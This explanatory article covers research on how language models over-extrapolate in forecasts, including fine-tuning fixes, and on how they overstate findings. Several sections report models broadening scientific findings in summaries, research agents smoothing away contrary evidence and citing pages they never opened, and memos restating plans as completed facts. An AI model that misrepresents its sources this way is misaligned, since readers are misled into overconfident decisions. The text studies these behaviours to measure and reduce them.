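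Economists use this second measure on surveys of professional forecasters because it doesn't require knowing the rule behind the series. But Afrouzi and colleagues warn that it measures the degree of overreaction poorly, especially when persistence is low. When ρ is 0, a forecaster who applies a persistence of 0.7 to both forecasts gets a coefficient of −0.67, while one who applies 0.1, which is nearly correct, gets −0.99.

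Random noise in the forecasts also makes the coefficient negative. If noise raises a forecast by 5, the revision also rises by 5, and the outcome minus the forecast falls by 5. A forecaster with no tendency to extrapolate can therefore appear to overreact.

### Why distant forecasts can be worse

People overreacted more at longer horizons. If their only mistake were a wrong value of ρ, their forecasts should instead get closer to the best forecasts as the horizon grows, as in the trend example.

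In the article's 2021 draft, Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues propose that people misjudge the series' long-run average because the latest value is uppermost in their minds. Suppose someone knows that ρ is 0.2 but, after seeing a 10, thinks the average is 4. They forecast 5.2 for the next period and still about 4 for five periods ahead, so the error doesn't fade as they forecast further into the future.

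Two changes to the screen support this explanation. Overreaction fell when the researchers drew a red line at zero, and it also fell when they made participants click on the value from ten periods earlier before forecasting. Knowing the form of the rule didn't help. Among MIT students forecasting a series with a persistence (ρ) of 0.2, perceived persistence was 0.65 for those who saw the formula without the value of ρ and 0.56 for those who didn't see the formula, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

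### Models that read the charts

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) gave the chart version to three larger models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and three smaller ones (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash), all from 2023 and 2024. Each model forecast 100 series at each of the six persistence levels, for five rounds per series.

The larger models' forecasts of the next value implied a persistence close to the true one at every level of persistence. The smaller models' forecasts implied too much persistence, most of all when the true persistence was low, as people's forecasts do. This bias matches GPT-4o's heavy reliance on the latest week when it ranked stocks.

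The larger models overreacted when they forecast five periods ahead. It's hard to tell how much this mattered, because Bini and colleagues plot the results as persistence per period, which is the fifth root of the weight on the latest value. Taking a fifth root magnifies small reactions. If a forecast for five periods ahead rises by 0.3 when the latest value rises by 10, the weight is 0.03 and the perceived persistence is 0.50. With a true persistence of 0.2, that would look like a severe bias, though the forecast would be off by only about 0.3.

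Telling the larger models the form of the rule made their next-value forecasts worse. Bini and colleagues suspect that too much information interferes with forecasting. Another possibility is that the models were misled by the description, which gave the range of ρ as 0 to 1. A model that therefore assumed a value near the middle of that range would overreact to the least persistent series.

They also tested whether an instruction could make models more rational, using sixteen questions from psychology experiments rather than the series. The instruction told the model to think of itself as a rational investor who maximises expected utility, an economist's standard for consistent choices. Across twelve models, it raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on questions about preferences, such as choosing between gambles. On questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities,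 the gain was 3.3 points and only marginally significant.

Longer instructions did no better. Bini and colleagues tested two on three questions about risky choices. A four-step procedure for calculating expected utility had no useful effect, and a summary of the mistakes people make, with an instruction to avoid them, reduced the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points.

### A model that reads the numbers

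Gao and colleagues ran the experiment with Qwen3-32B, which they also tested on stocks. Qwen3 can't read charts, so they gave it the 40 values as text and asked how much the series would change over the next two periods. They measured overreaction with the error-revision coefficient, b, which was negative and highly significant at every persistence level.

They also tried the same two prompts as in the stock test. The rational-investor line changed almost nothing, with coefficients from −0.472 at a persistence of 0 to −0.255 at 1. The warning about extrapolation bias helped more, but it helped least at a persistence of 0, where any reaction to the latest value is a mistake. For comparison, the last column below gives the coefficients calculated for a forecaster who makes the best possible forecasts and then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 15 to each one.

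| True persistence | Qwen3 | Qwen3 with the warning | Best forecast plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.456 | −0.438 | −0.50 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.344 | −0.48 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.286 | −0.44 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.224 | −0.38 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.155 | −0.32 |
| 1 | −0.260 | −0.150 | −0.26 |

Gao and colleagues point out that the coefficient shrinks steadily as persistence rises, as it does with people. But the noisy forecaster doesn't extrapolate at all, and its coefficients follow the same pattern and are nearly the same size. Qwen3 always gave its most probable answer, so its word choice involved little randomness, but its forecasts could still vary from one series to the next for reasons unrelated to the best forecast.

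Noise probably isn't the whole explanation, because Qwen3's forecasts were more spread out than this noise would make them. Their standard deviation was almost the same as that of the series at every persistence level from 0 to 0.8, which is what would happen if the model mostly repeated the latest value. But repetition can't be the whole explanation either, because at a persistence of 1 repeating the latest value is the best forecast and would give a coefficient of 0, whereas Qwen3 got −0.260. Regressing its forecasts on the latest value would help to separate the two explanations, but Gao and colleagues don't report that regression for the simulated series.

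### Do larger models overreact?

Bini and colleagues found that larger models were close to rational when predicting the next value, while Gao and colleagues found overreaction at every level. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Gao and colleagues tested Qwen3, which is closer in size to the smaller models in Bini and colleagues' study, and those models also overreacted. Qwen3 has 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Bini and colleagues cite unofficial estimates of 20 billion for Claude 3 Haiku, 30 billion for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and about a trillion for each of the three larger models.

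The measures also differ. If a large model's forecasts were noisy but right on average, its perceived persistence would equal the true persistence, so Bini and colleagues would call it rational. But its error-revision coefficient would be negative, so Gao and colleagues would say that it overreacted.

The form of the question may also matter, because a chart makes it easy to see where a series usually lies, while a list of 40 numbers ends with the latest one. Gao and colleagues also asked for changes instead of values, because they believe people start from the last value and judge where it will move next. A model that answers "no change" has a perceived persistence of 1 for any series.

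A different forecasting task suggests that a model's size alone doesn't determine how much it over-extrapolates. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested several models, including GPT-4, on experiments in which people had forecast the next day's demand for a product. It measured how strongly forecasts reacted to new figures. The right reaction was 0 when demand was stable and 0.94 when it was unstable, while people's reactions were 0.59 and 0.89. Like people, the models reacted too much when demand was stable and too little when it was unstable. They reacted less than people in both cases, so they were closer to the right reaction when demand was stable but further from it when demand was unstable.

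Testing whether model size matters would require giving large and small models the same series, as charts and as numbers, and calculating both measures for each. The test should also use newer models, because many of them can write and run code. A model that fitted a regression to the 40 values before answering would come close to the best forecast without having to judge the persistence by eye.

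### Training on the best forecasts

Prompts had reduced the overreaction but not eliminated it, so Gao and colleagues tried fine-tuning. They simulated 128 new series for each of the six persistence levels and made about 30,000 questions from them, like those in the test. The target answer to each question was the best forecast under the rule that generated the series. The value that came next would have been a worse target because it includes an unpredictable shock.

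Changing all 32 billion parameters would be expensive and could damage the model's other abilities. The researchers used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small correction to them. A language model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, x, and multiplies it by large tables of parameters. If W₀ is one of these tables, LoRA adds a correction to its output:

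output = W₀x + BAx

Table A reduces x to a few numbers, and table B expands them back to the full length. The rank of the correction is how many numbers A reduces x to. If W₀ has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. With a rank of 8, A and B together contain only 80,000.

B starts as all zeros, so at first the model answers as before. During training, the model answers a question, and the program compares the answer with the best forecast and adjusts A and B slightly to reduce the difference. The researchers checked the model on a separate set of series and stopped training when its forecasts there no longer improved. They then added BA to W₀, so the corrected model runs as fast as the original. The training cost a few hundred dollars in total.

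On new series, the coefficient shrank from −0.456 to −0.073 at a persistence of 0 and from −0.260 to −0.027 at a persistence of 1. None of the six coefficients differed significantly from zero.

### Did the forecasts become more accurate?

A coefficient near zero doesn't mean that the forecasts are good, and it is particularly misleading at a persistence of 0. At that persistence, the fine-tuned model's forecasts had a standard deviation of 4.0 for the next value and 12.1 for two periods ahead. When the two sets of forecasts are unrelated, this difference alone gives a coefficient of about −0.10. If the two-period forecasts had varied as little as the next-value forecasts, they would have been better, but the coefficient would have been about −0.50, worse than the original model's.

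The spread of the forecasts is better evidence. The best forecast is ρ times the latest value, so it should hardly move when persistence is low and move a lot when it is high. These are the standard deviations of the next-value forecasts:

| True persistence | Best forecast | Original Qwen3 | Fine-tuned Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18.9 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 4.1 | 21.1 | 6.1 |
| 0.4 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 9.5 |
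| 0.6 | 15.0 | 24.9 | 14.8 |
| 0.8 | 26.7 | 34.5 | 25.9 |

The fine-tuned model seems to have learned to judge persistence from the 40 values. If it had only learned to shrink every forecast by the same proportion, its spread couldn't match the best forecast's at persistence levels of both 0.2 and 0.8.

The gain in accuracy at a persistence of 0 follows from these numbers. The shocks make an average squared error of 400 unavoidable, and any variation in the forecasts adds to it. The original model's forecasts added about 357, and the fine-tuned model's added 16.

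Forecasts for two periods ahead improved less with fine-tuning. At a persistence of 0, the added error fell from about 459 to 182, but the average forecast rose from 3.0 to 6.0, when the best forecast was 0. The error-revision coefficient can't detect a steady bias like this, because the constant in the regression absorbs it.

The test series also had the same six persistence levels as the training series. Gao and colleagues don't report how the model does on series generated by a different rule or with an average far from zero, so it may have learned to estimate persistence only for series much like these. They expect LoRA to preserve the model's other abilities but don't report testing this.

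### From simulated series to stocks

No one can calculate the best forecast for a stock, so Gao and colleagues used the returns that followed as training targets. They trained a separate version of Qwen3 on data from 2001 to 2011, used 2012 to 2015 to decide when to stop training, and tested it on 2016 to 2024. The weight on the latest month's return fell from 0.394 to −0.120, so the model's forecasts were now lower for stocks with higher recent returns.

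Recent winners did slightly worse in those years, but the actual weight was only −0.048, barely distinguishable from zero. The fine-tuned model's weight was much closer to this than the original model's, but it predicted a reversal two and a half times as strong as the actual one.

Fine-tuning also changed the relationship between forecast and actual returns from negative to positive. When the original model forecast a return 1 percentage point higher for one stock than for another in the same month, the first stock's actual return was 0.07 points lower on average. After fine-tuning, it was 0.14 points higher. If the forecasts were well calibrated, it would be 1 point higher, so the fine-tuned model still exaggerated the differences between stocks about sevenfold. Each set of forecasts explained only 0.1% of the variation in returns.

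Even the 0.14 may be too favourable. The regression behind it adjusts for each company's average return over the whole nine years, which no investor could have known beforehand. When Gao and colleagues dropped this adjustment for the two prompts they tried, the relation between forecasts and returns shrank by more than half and was no longer significant. They don't report the same check for the fine-tuned model.

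Fine-tuning also made the model too optimistic. The original model's forecasts averaged 1.1% a month, the same as actual returns, and the fine-tuned model's averaged 2.9%. But the fine-tuned model's forecasts varied less, which reduced their squared error by more than the optimism increased it. If forecasts and returns are unrelated, which is nearly true, the averages and spreads that Gao and colleagues report imply an average squared error of about 99 for the original model and 87 for the fine-tuned one, in squared percentage points. Forecasting 1.1% for every stock in every month would have given an error of 79.

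The stock version therefore improved mostly by reacting less to past returns. It seems to have gone from strongly favouring recent winners to tilting weakly against them, a pattern it learned from one eleven-year period. If winners began to keep winning, the new tilt would be wrong, and the test doesn't show that the model would adjust. An ordinary regression fitted to the same training years would also have found such a tilt, and comparing the two would show whether the language model added anything.

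## Summaries and research reports that claim more than their sources

In the stock and simulated-series experiments, researchers asked models for forecasts. A model can also make a projection without being asked, by overgeneralising a finding. For example, if a drug reduced pain among the participants in a six-week trial, a model might write in its summary that "the drug reduces pain".

When a summary changes "reduced pain in this trial" to "reduces pain", it turns a description of past measurements into a statement that implies the next patient will probably feel better too, whatever their age or illness and however long they take the drug. The trial may justify that expectation for patients much like its participants, but someone who has only the summary can't tell who those participants were.

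Researchers check a general claim, such as "the drug reduces pain", by comparing it with its source. A single patient who feels no relief wouldn't refute the claim, and there is no date after which it can be scored, as there is for a forecast such as "the drug will win approval by June".

### How often summaries broaden a finding

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, made this comparison for 4,900 summaries by ten models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models summarised abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and some of them also summarised full articles. Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three types of broad claim in the statements of results, which these invented examples illustrate:

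| Type of broad claim | Narrower original | Broader summary |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, about a whole category with no quantity | Most patients in the trial had less pain | Patients who take the drug have less pain |
| Present tense | The drug reduced pain in 60% of patients | The drug reduces pain in 60% of patients |
| Guide to action | The drug reduced pain | Doctors should offer the drug |

A text with at least one such claim counted as generalised. The overgeneralisation rate is the share of summaries that were generalised minus the share of original texts that were. For example, 20 of the 100 medical abstracts and 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them were generalised, so the rate was 45%.

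The three worst models were ChatGPT-4o, with rates from 45% to 60% depending on the test, DeepSeek, with 26% to 67%, and Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B, with 69% to 73%. Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest rates, from −1% to 20%, and their summaries of abstracts weren't reliably broader than the originals. The most common change was dropping the quantity from a claim, so that "most patients" became "patients".

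Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, 88 were already generalised, which left little room for the models to broaden them. Peters and Chin-Yee compared each summary with the wording of the original and didn't judge whether the evidence supported that wording. A summary that repeats a scientist's overgeneralisation therefore counts as faithful, while one that broadens a cautious sentence counts as overgeneralised even if other research supports the broader claim. The rates measure how often summaries go beyond their sources, which isn't quite the same as the share of projections that are unwarranted.

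### Asking for accuracy made it worse

Each model in the next table received three versions of the request. One simply asked for a summary, another told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the last told it to avoid inaccuracies. The numbers are generalised summaries out of 100 medical abstracts, of which 20 were generalised to begin with:

| Model | Simple request | Step by step | Avoid inaccuracies |
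|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |

All three models did worst when asked for accuracy. Across all the summaries of abstracts, this request nearly doubled the odds of a broad claim compared with the simple request (p = 0.02). The step-by-step request had no clear effect.

A model could remove every inaccuracy it recognised, such as an incorrect dose, and still leave in "The drug reduces pain", because that sentence isn't wrong in the same way. That would explain why the request didn't help, but not why it did harm.

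Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's wording is, made more difference. The odds of a broad claim were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. People who use a chatbot's ordinary website usually can't change this setting.

The table also shows that newer OpenAI models did worse than older ones on the same abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee report this tendency among the models they tested, though the newer Claude models were an exception.

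### Does a simple summary need a broad claim?

A summary for lay readers can reasonably leave out detail. Someone with back pain wants to know what a trial means for them, and a full account of the participants and statistical methods could make that hard to find. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad claims are sometimes useful for this reason, and that generics can make complicated findings accessible.

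Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with human experts, using 100 articles that both had summarised. The expert summaries came from NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises new medical research for clinicians. The odds that a model's summary was generalised were 4.85 times the odds for an expert's summary (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

If half of the experts' summaries contained a broad claim, an odds ratio of 4.85 would imply that 83% of the models' summaries did. Broad claims would then be less than twice as common in the models' summaries, not nearly five times. The ratio also combines models with very different results. The odds of a broad claim were 2.1 times the experts' for GPT-4 Turbo, 17 times for ChatGPT-4o and 29 times for DeepSeek. Half of the 600 article summaries came from three runs of ChatGPT-4, and none came from Claude, which had done best on the abstracts.

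The experts' summaries had about 1.3 times the articles' odds of making a broad claim. That difference could easily be due to chance, although 100 articles are too few to rule out a moderate increase. Experts can therefore shorten a paper without broadening its claims nearly as much as these models did.

But clinicians aren't lay readers, so this answers only part of the objection. A fuller test would use summaries that experts write for patients and tell the models who the readers are. Even so, a lay summary that leaves out who took part extends the claim to everyone, and lay readers are the least likely to notice. Leaving out the statistical method doesn't broaden the claim in this way. Adding the participants and the duration can take only eight words, as in "in adults with back pain, over six weeks".

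### Research agents that smooth over disagreement

Those models are now old, and each summary covered a single text. Research agents search the web, collect many documents and write a long report with citations, so they also have to decide what mixed evidence shows. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven such systems, including several based on models from 2026.

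A smoothed claim draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence and has some support, but it is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole warrants. Checking the citations one at a time can miss this, because each cited document may support the claim while also containing an exception that the report leaves out.

Singha Roy and colleagues' measure, SmoothScore, uses language models to check a report's conclusions against the documents it cites. One model extracts the main conclusions. For each one, a supporting agent searches all the cited documents for evidence that supports it, and a sceptical agent searches the same documents for anything that limits or contradicts it. The program groups the evidence by topic, and a judge model then scores the conclusion from 1, for no smoothing, to 5, for a fundamentally misleading claim. The researchers treat a score of 3 or more as material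 smoothing and 4 or more as severe.

In one case, a report concluded that generating images as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates text, looked more promising than the approach used by Stable Diffusion. The supporting agent found that people preferred images from Emu3, a token-based model, to those from a version of Stable Diffusion. The sceptical agent found that Emu3 had scored lower on an automated test in the same paper. Anyone who checked only the first result would have accepted the conclusion.

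The researchers used four sets of research questions. These are the results for the largest, ResearcherBench, which supplied about 65 reports and more than 400 claims per system:

| System | Average score | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 1.93 | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 1.95 | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 2.36 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
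| QUEST | 2.50 | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 2.52 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu | 2.57 | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27 | 93.4% | 35.3% |

Every system materially smoothed at least 22% of its claims on every set of questions. The companies also rank differently than in the 2025 study, where Claude models had the lowest rates and newer OpenAI models did much worse. The tasks and measures are too different to show whether either company's models improved or declined, but doing well on summaries evidently doesn't guarantee doing well on research reports.

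The percentages are less certain than the order. Two people scored 73 of the claims without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score 58% of the time, and the judge model matched one of them 56% of the time. When the judge found material smoothing, that person agreed only 62% of the time. A human reader would therefore accept some of the claims in the third column, and the judge presumably missed others that belong there.

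The number of documents cited probably explains little of Gemini's result. Gemini cited two to five times as many documents as the OpenAI models, which gave the sceptical agent more places to find an exception. But within each system, reports that cited more documents scored almost the same as reports that cited fewer.

Many overstated claims predict results in cases that nobody has tested. One report described three techniques that can each make a large model more efficient to run, and concluded that using them together would let models grow very large without slowing down. None of its sources had tested the combination, and each technique adds overhead. Another report claimed that a method for training models across separate institutions "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences between the institutions' data, although performance still fell as those differences grew.

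The form of the question also seems to matter. When users asked which of two approaches was more promising, agents tended to pick one and drop the qualifications that made the choice difficult. When users asked for an overview of a topic, agents were more likely to generalize one finding to the whole field.

### Instructions help more when the model has the documents

The agents opened few of the documents they cited. On ResearcherBench, GPT-5.6 Luna opened 95 of its 496 cited documents (19%) and relied on short search excerpts for the rest. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). Each wrote more than 40 of its 65 reports without opening any cited page. Search excerpts will rarely include an exception reported deep in a paper.

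Singha Roy and colleagues therefore gave both models the full text of the documents that their original reports had cited and had them write new reports with web search turned off. They also tried adding instructions to calibrate the claims, with and without the documents. The table shows the share of claims that were materially smoothed on 61 of the questions:

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
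|---|---|---|
| Original web search | 29.4% | 60.9% |
| Web search with calibration instructions | 25.7% | 44.2% |
| Full documents | 23.4% | 50.7% |
| Full documents with calibration instructions | 12.1% | 25.1% |

The instructions alone barely helped Luna, and the full documents alone helped both models only modestly. Together, they removed more than half of the materially smoothed claims, a larger reduction than the sum of the two separate improvements. A model has to see an exception to report it, and even then may leave it out unless the user asks for it.

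This is a much better result than Peters and Chin-Yee got by asking for accuracy. One likely reason is that calibration instructions directly address how strong a claim should be, whereas "avoid inaccuracies" doesn't. The experiments also used different models and measures, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the wording of the request.

With both changes, the new reports were 30% to 40% longer than the originals and contained only slightly fewer conclusions, so they didn't avoid smoothing by saying less. The main point often remained, with its limits restored. One original report, on systems that keep learning new tasks, advised that protection for old knowledge should be "soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen", although its sources included successful methods that froze it. The new version recommended protecting old knowledge and listed both kinds of method, and the score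 improved from 4 to 1.

### When a lost caveat changes a decision

SmoothScore measures how far a claim departs from its evidence, but not whether the difference matters. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether summaries of company documents change investment decisions.

The researchers used 300 management discussions from quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers present results and take questions, all from large American companies in the S&P 100. A model reduced each document to 20 bullet points, about 4% of its original length. Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then read either the full document or the bullet points. They gave probabilities that the company's stock return over the next quarter would be below −5%, between −5% and 5%, or above 5%. The most probable range counted as the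 decision.

The deciding models changed their decisions 7.0% of the time when they reread the same filing, and 31.5% of the time when they read GPT-5.4 mini's summary of it instead. For earnings calls, the figures were 5.7% and 24.9%.

Lee and colleagues had a model sort the facts in each document into headlines, context and boilerplate. Context means caveats, comparisons and other facts that affect how a reader should interpret a headline. It made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. When the researchers added the missing context to summaries that had changed a decision, 37% of those decisions changed back. Only 16% to 19% changed back when they added the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts, so the extra length alone doesn't explain the effect of adding context.

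A summary can turn an uncertain prospect into a forecast, as happened with an earnings call by Lockheed Martin, an American arms manufacturer. Managers said the opportunity from Golden Dome, a planned American missile-defence system, was fluid and could not yet be quantified. They also warned that the charges they had taken on older programmes couldn't guarantee an end to problems there. GPT-5.4 mini's summary presented munitions and Golden Dome as "the main new upside" and left out the warning. DeepSeek V4 Flash's summary kept both qualifications. Gemini was neutral after reading either the full transcript or DeepSeek's summary, but predicted a gain of more than 5% after reading GPT-5.4 mini's.

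Some summaries made the deciding models more pessimistic, so the flip rate includes distortion in both directions, not only overstatements like this one. It also doesn't show which decision was better, because Lee and colleagues compared the summaries with the models' own readings of the full documents and not with the judgement of human analysts.

### Keeping the caveats in the same space

Lee and colleagues also tested whether a short summary has room for qualifications. They kept the limit of 20 bullet points but asked for the comparisons, caveats and opposing evidence that made each point meaningful. The summaries stayed at about 4% of the original length, and changed decisions fell from 31.5% to 21.2% for filings and from 24.9% to 22.1% for calls. The drop for calls could be due to chance.

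The caveats may not explain all of the improvement. The new prompt also told the summarising model that another model would make an investment decision from its bullet points, and that it should preserve the direction and confidence of the original. Stating the purpose of the summary may have helped by itself. The improved prompt also wasn't enough in the Lockheed Martin case, where both summaries came from it.

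Lee and colleagues then added an agent that compared two summaries, checked their disagreements against the source and chose the summary that overclaimed less. In the Lockheed Martin case, it chose DeepSeek's. The share of decisions that changed fell to 19.5% for filings and 19.9% for calls, but the gain over the improved prompt alone was too small to distinguish from chance. In early trials, letting the agent rewrite the summaries had made the decisions less faithful, so the final version could only choose between them.

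Lee and colleagues also report that, in a commercial system that forecasts share returns, forecasts from the chosen summaries had an 8.3% higher correlation with actual returns than forecasts from the full documents, and a 23.8% higher correlation than forecasts from ordinary summaries. These are relative changes, and they give neither the correlations nor a margin of error. If the correlations were close to zero, as they often are for share returns, an 8.3% improvement would be tiny and could easily be due to luck over three quarters.

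### What fact-checking leaves uncounted

A report could pass a check of every number and still claim more than its sources support. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four systems write 1,440 investment memos about 30 companies. They used a program to compare 77,272 claims in the memos with the official documents the systems had received.

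The documents contradicted between 1.17% and 1.77% of each system's claims. Because a memo contains about 50 or 60 claims, between 36.94% and 41.11% of memos had at least one contradicted claim. The errors weren't spread evenly. If each of Codex's 63 claims per memo had an independent 1.77% chance of being wrong, 68% of its memos would contain an error. Only 37% did, but those memos averaged three errors each. (Codex is OpenAI's agent, and here it used GPT-5.5.)

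Human reviewers confirmed 188 of the 200 contradictions they checked, so most are real. The program's "verified" label is harder to assess because the paper leaves the results of that check blank.

Most of the contradictions were wrong figures or growth rates, and none came from the program's check of statements against management's guidance about the future. This doesn't show that the memos were careful about the future, because a filing can refute a wrong sales figure but usually can't refute a confident statement about what happens after the filing. Many of those statements would fall into categories that Luo and colleagues don't count as errors. Between 5% and 11% of claims were "unverified", meaning the program found too little evidence to settle them. Between 8% and 19% were "not applicable", which includes matters of judgement, such as the conclusion in a memo on the retailer Home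 Depot that the investment view was "constructive".

An investment practitioner who read some of the memos closely found that they sometimes described events from after the reporting period as established facts. The program often can't mark such a statement as refuted because nothing in the documents contradicts it, even when the memo's whole outlook depends on it. The system may have learned of the event in training, which is leakage, or it may have reported a plan as a completed event, for example by changing "the company expects to finish the factory in June" to "the company finished the factory in June".

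*InFi-Check*, a method for fact-checking text written by language models, includes an error type for predictions restated as facts. That label would apply to the factory example whether or not the company finished on time, because the error is the change from an expectation to a fact. It wouldn't apply to a forecast that the model added itself, because the source would contain no prediction to compare it with.

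### Do grading schemes reward reports for looking ahead?

Models may also add projections because the people or programs that grade reports reward them. *TVIR* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 100 research tasks and a grading scheme that includes a scale for "Actionable Forward-Looking Insight". A judge model gives a report 1 or 2 out of 10 if it offers almost no practical implications or thoughts about the future, and 3 or 4 if its remarks are vague or standard. A score of 9 or 10 requires clear, specific and well-justified implications that follow from the analysis.

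Unsupported predictions therefore don't earn top scores, at least if the judge applies the scale properly. The bottom of the scale is more of a concern, because even boilerplate about the future scores higher than leaving the future out, including on topics where the evidence supports no forecast.

Other parts of the scheme, by contrast, discourage overclaiming. A separate scale rewards reports that examine their assumptions and limitations, and another check penalises a report that says its results are restricted but later presents them as broadly applicable. But that check detects only contradictions within the report, so it misses a report that never mentions the restriction. The citation check covers only statements that have a citation, so it would miss a forecast without one.

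The effect on the final score is small but could matter when systems have similar scores. If the five scales for analytical depth count equally, the forward-looking scale makes up 4% of the text score and 2% of the overall score. Raising a system's rating on that scale from 2 to 9 would add about 1.4 points out of 100, more than the 0.9 points that separated the two best systems in the comparison.

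Many of the tasks also include questions about the future. One is whether a settlement over the Parthenon Marbles would lead to a "hollowing out" of Western museums. That question calls for a forecast, so a low mark for ignoring it is reasonable. The incentive to forecast is more worrying if graders use the same scale when a user asks only what the evidence shows.

Nobody seems to have shown that such grading causes overreach. Ma and colleagues used their scheme to compare finished systems and didn't test whether training for higher marks on the forward-looking scale would make a model's claims less warranted. Luo and colleagues' investment memos don't provide evidence of this either. They list a section on forward-looking signals among the requirements for each memo, but the prompt in their appendix has no such section, and they didn't compare memos written with and without one.

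One result suggests that adding caveats need not lower a report's score. Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 revise their ResearcherBench reports using evidence found by the supporting and sceptical agents. A different model then graded the revisions against expert-written criteria for overall quality. Luna's average rose from 68.3 to 72.7 and Sonnet 5's from 64.4 to 76.4, while revision without new material added about a point or less. The gain can't be credited to the caveats alone, because the revised reports were two to three times as long as the originals and the supporting evidence may have helped as much as the caveats.

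## Checking whether a model's probabilities agree with each other

A forecast about 2028 can't be scored until then, but anyone can check today whether it agrees with the same model's forecast of the opposite outcome. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to 100%. If a model gives 70% to "the bill will pass by 2028" and 60% to "the bill will not pass by 2028", the two sum to 130%, so at least one is wrong whether or not the bill passes. Forecasts that break such rules are called inconsistent or incoherent.

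### A bet that can't lose

Researchers measure inconsistency by how much money a trader could make from it. Suppose the forecaster treats its probabilities as prices for tickets that pay $1 if the event happens. It will pay $0.70 for a ticket on the bill passing and $0.60 for a ticket on the bill not passing. The trader sells it both tickets for $1.30. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the trader pays back $1 and keeps $0.30 whether or not the bill passes. If the two probabilities summed to less than 100%, the trader would buy both tickets instead.

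The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that a set of probabilities obeys the laws of probability exactly when no such sure win exists. But a trader facing fixed prices could repeat the bet forever, so a measure needs some limit on the profit. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) limits the total stake to $1. In this example, the trader trades half a ticket of each kind and makes a sure profit of $0.15. Each answer has to move by the same amount, 15 percentage points, to 55% and 45%, for the two to add up to 100%.

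Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, let the price change as the trader bets. Under their rule, moving a price from p₀ to p earns ln(p/p₀) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) if it doesn't. Either amount can be negative. The trader's best plan is to move "will pass" from 70% to 55.5% and "will not pass" from 60% to 44.5%:

if the bill passes: ln(0.555/0.70) + ln(0.555/0.40) = −0.2321 + 0.3275 = 0.0954

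if it doesn't: ln(0.445/0.30) + ln(0.445/0.60) = 0.3943 − 0.2989 = 0.0954

The logarithms make the measure stricter near 0% and 100%. If a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, the total is ten points off and the sure profit is 0.010. Answers of 89% and 1% are also ten points off, but the profit is 0.057. The larger profit seems right, because those answers put the chance of the event not happening at both 11% and 1%.

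### Ten checks and how well they track accuracy

The simplest check compares the probabilities a model gives to an event and its opposite. Paleka and colleagues used ten rules, including several about combined and conditional events, to test models from 2024 such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. They asked each question separately so that a model's answers couldn't influence each other. The questions came from two forecasting sites and from news articles, and all resolved after the models' training data ended.

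The next table shows five of the rules. The second column gives the share of tests on questions from the forecasting sites in which OpenAI's o1-mini was at least as inconsistent as a forecaster answering 50% and 60%. The last two columns give the correlation across models between inconsistency and the Brier score. A positive number means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

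| Rule | o1-mini failures | Correlation, site questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite sum to 100% | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of one question get the same answer | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| An event is no likelier than something it implies | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| "A and B" stays within the limits set by A and B | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) × P(B if A happens) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |

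The simplest rule was a poor guide to accuracy. On the news questions, models whose answers about opposites agreed better tended to forecast slightly worse. The rule about conditional events was the best guide on the site questions and a good one on the news questions, possibly because it's harder to satisfy by accident. A model that answers 50% to everything passes the first two rules but fails the conditional one, because 50% of 50% is 25%.

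These correlations rest on very few forecasters. Paleka and colleagues list 15, several of them the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning, and they left out any that scored worse than 0.25. With so few, the margins of error for even 0.60 and −0.36 overlap. Better models may also just be better at both tasks, as the researchers acknowledge. All ten rules combined predicted accuracy only a little better than the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam that has nothing to do with forecasting, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.49 compared with 0.55 and 0.38.

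### Small changes that make newer models inconsistent

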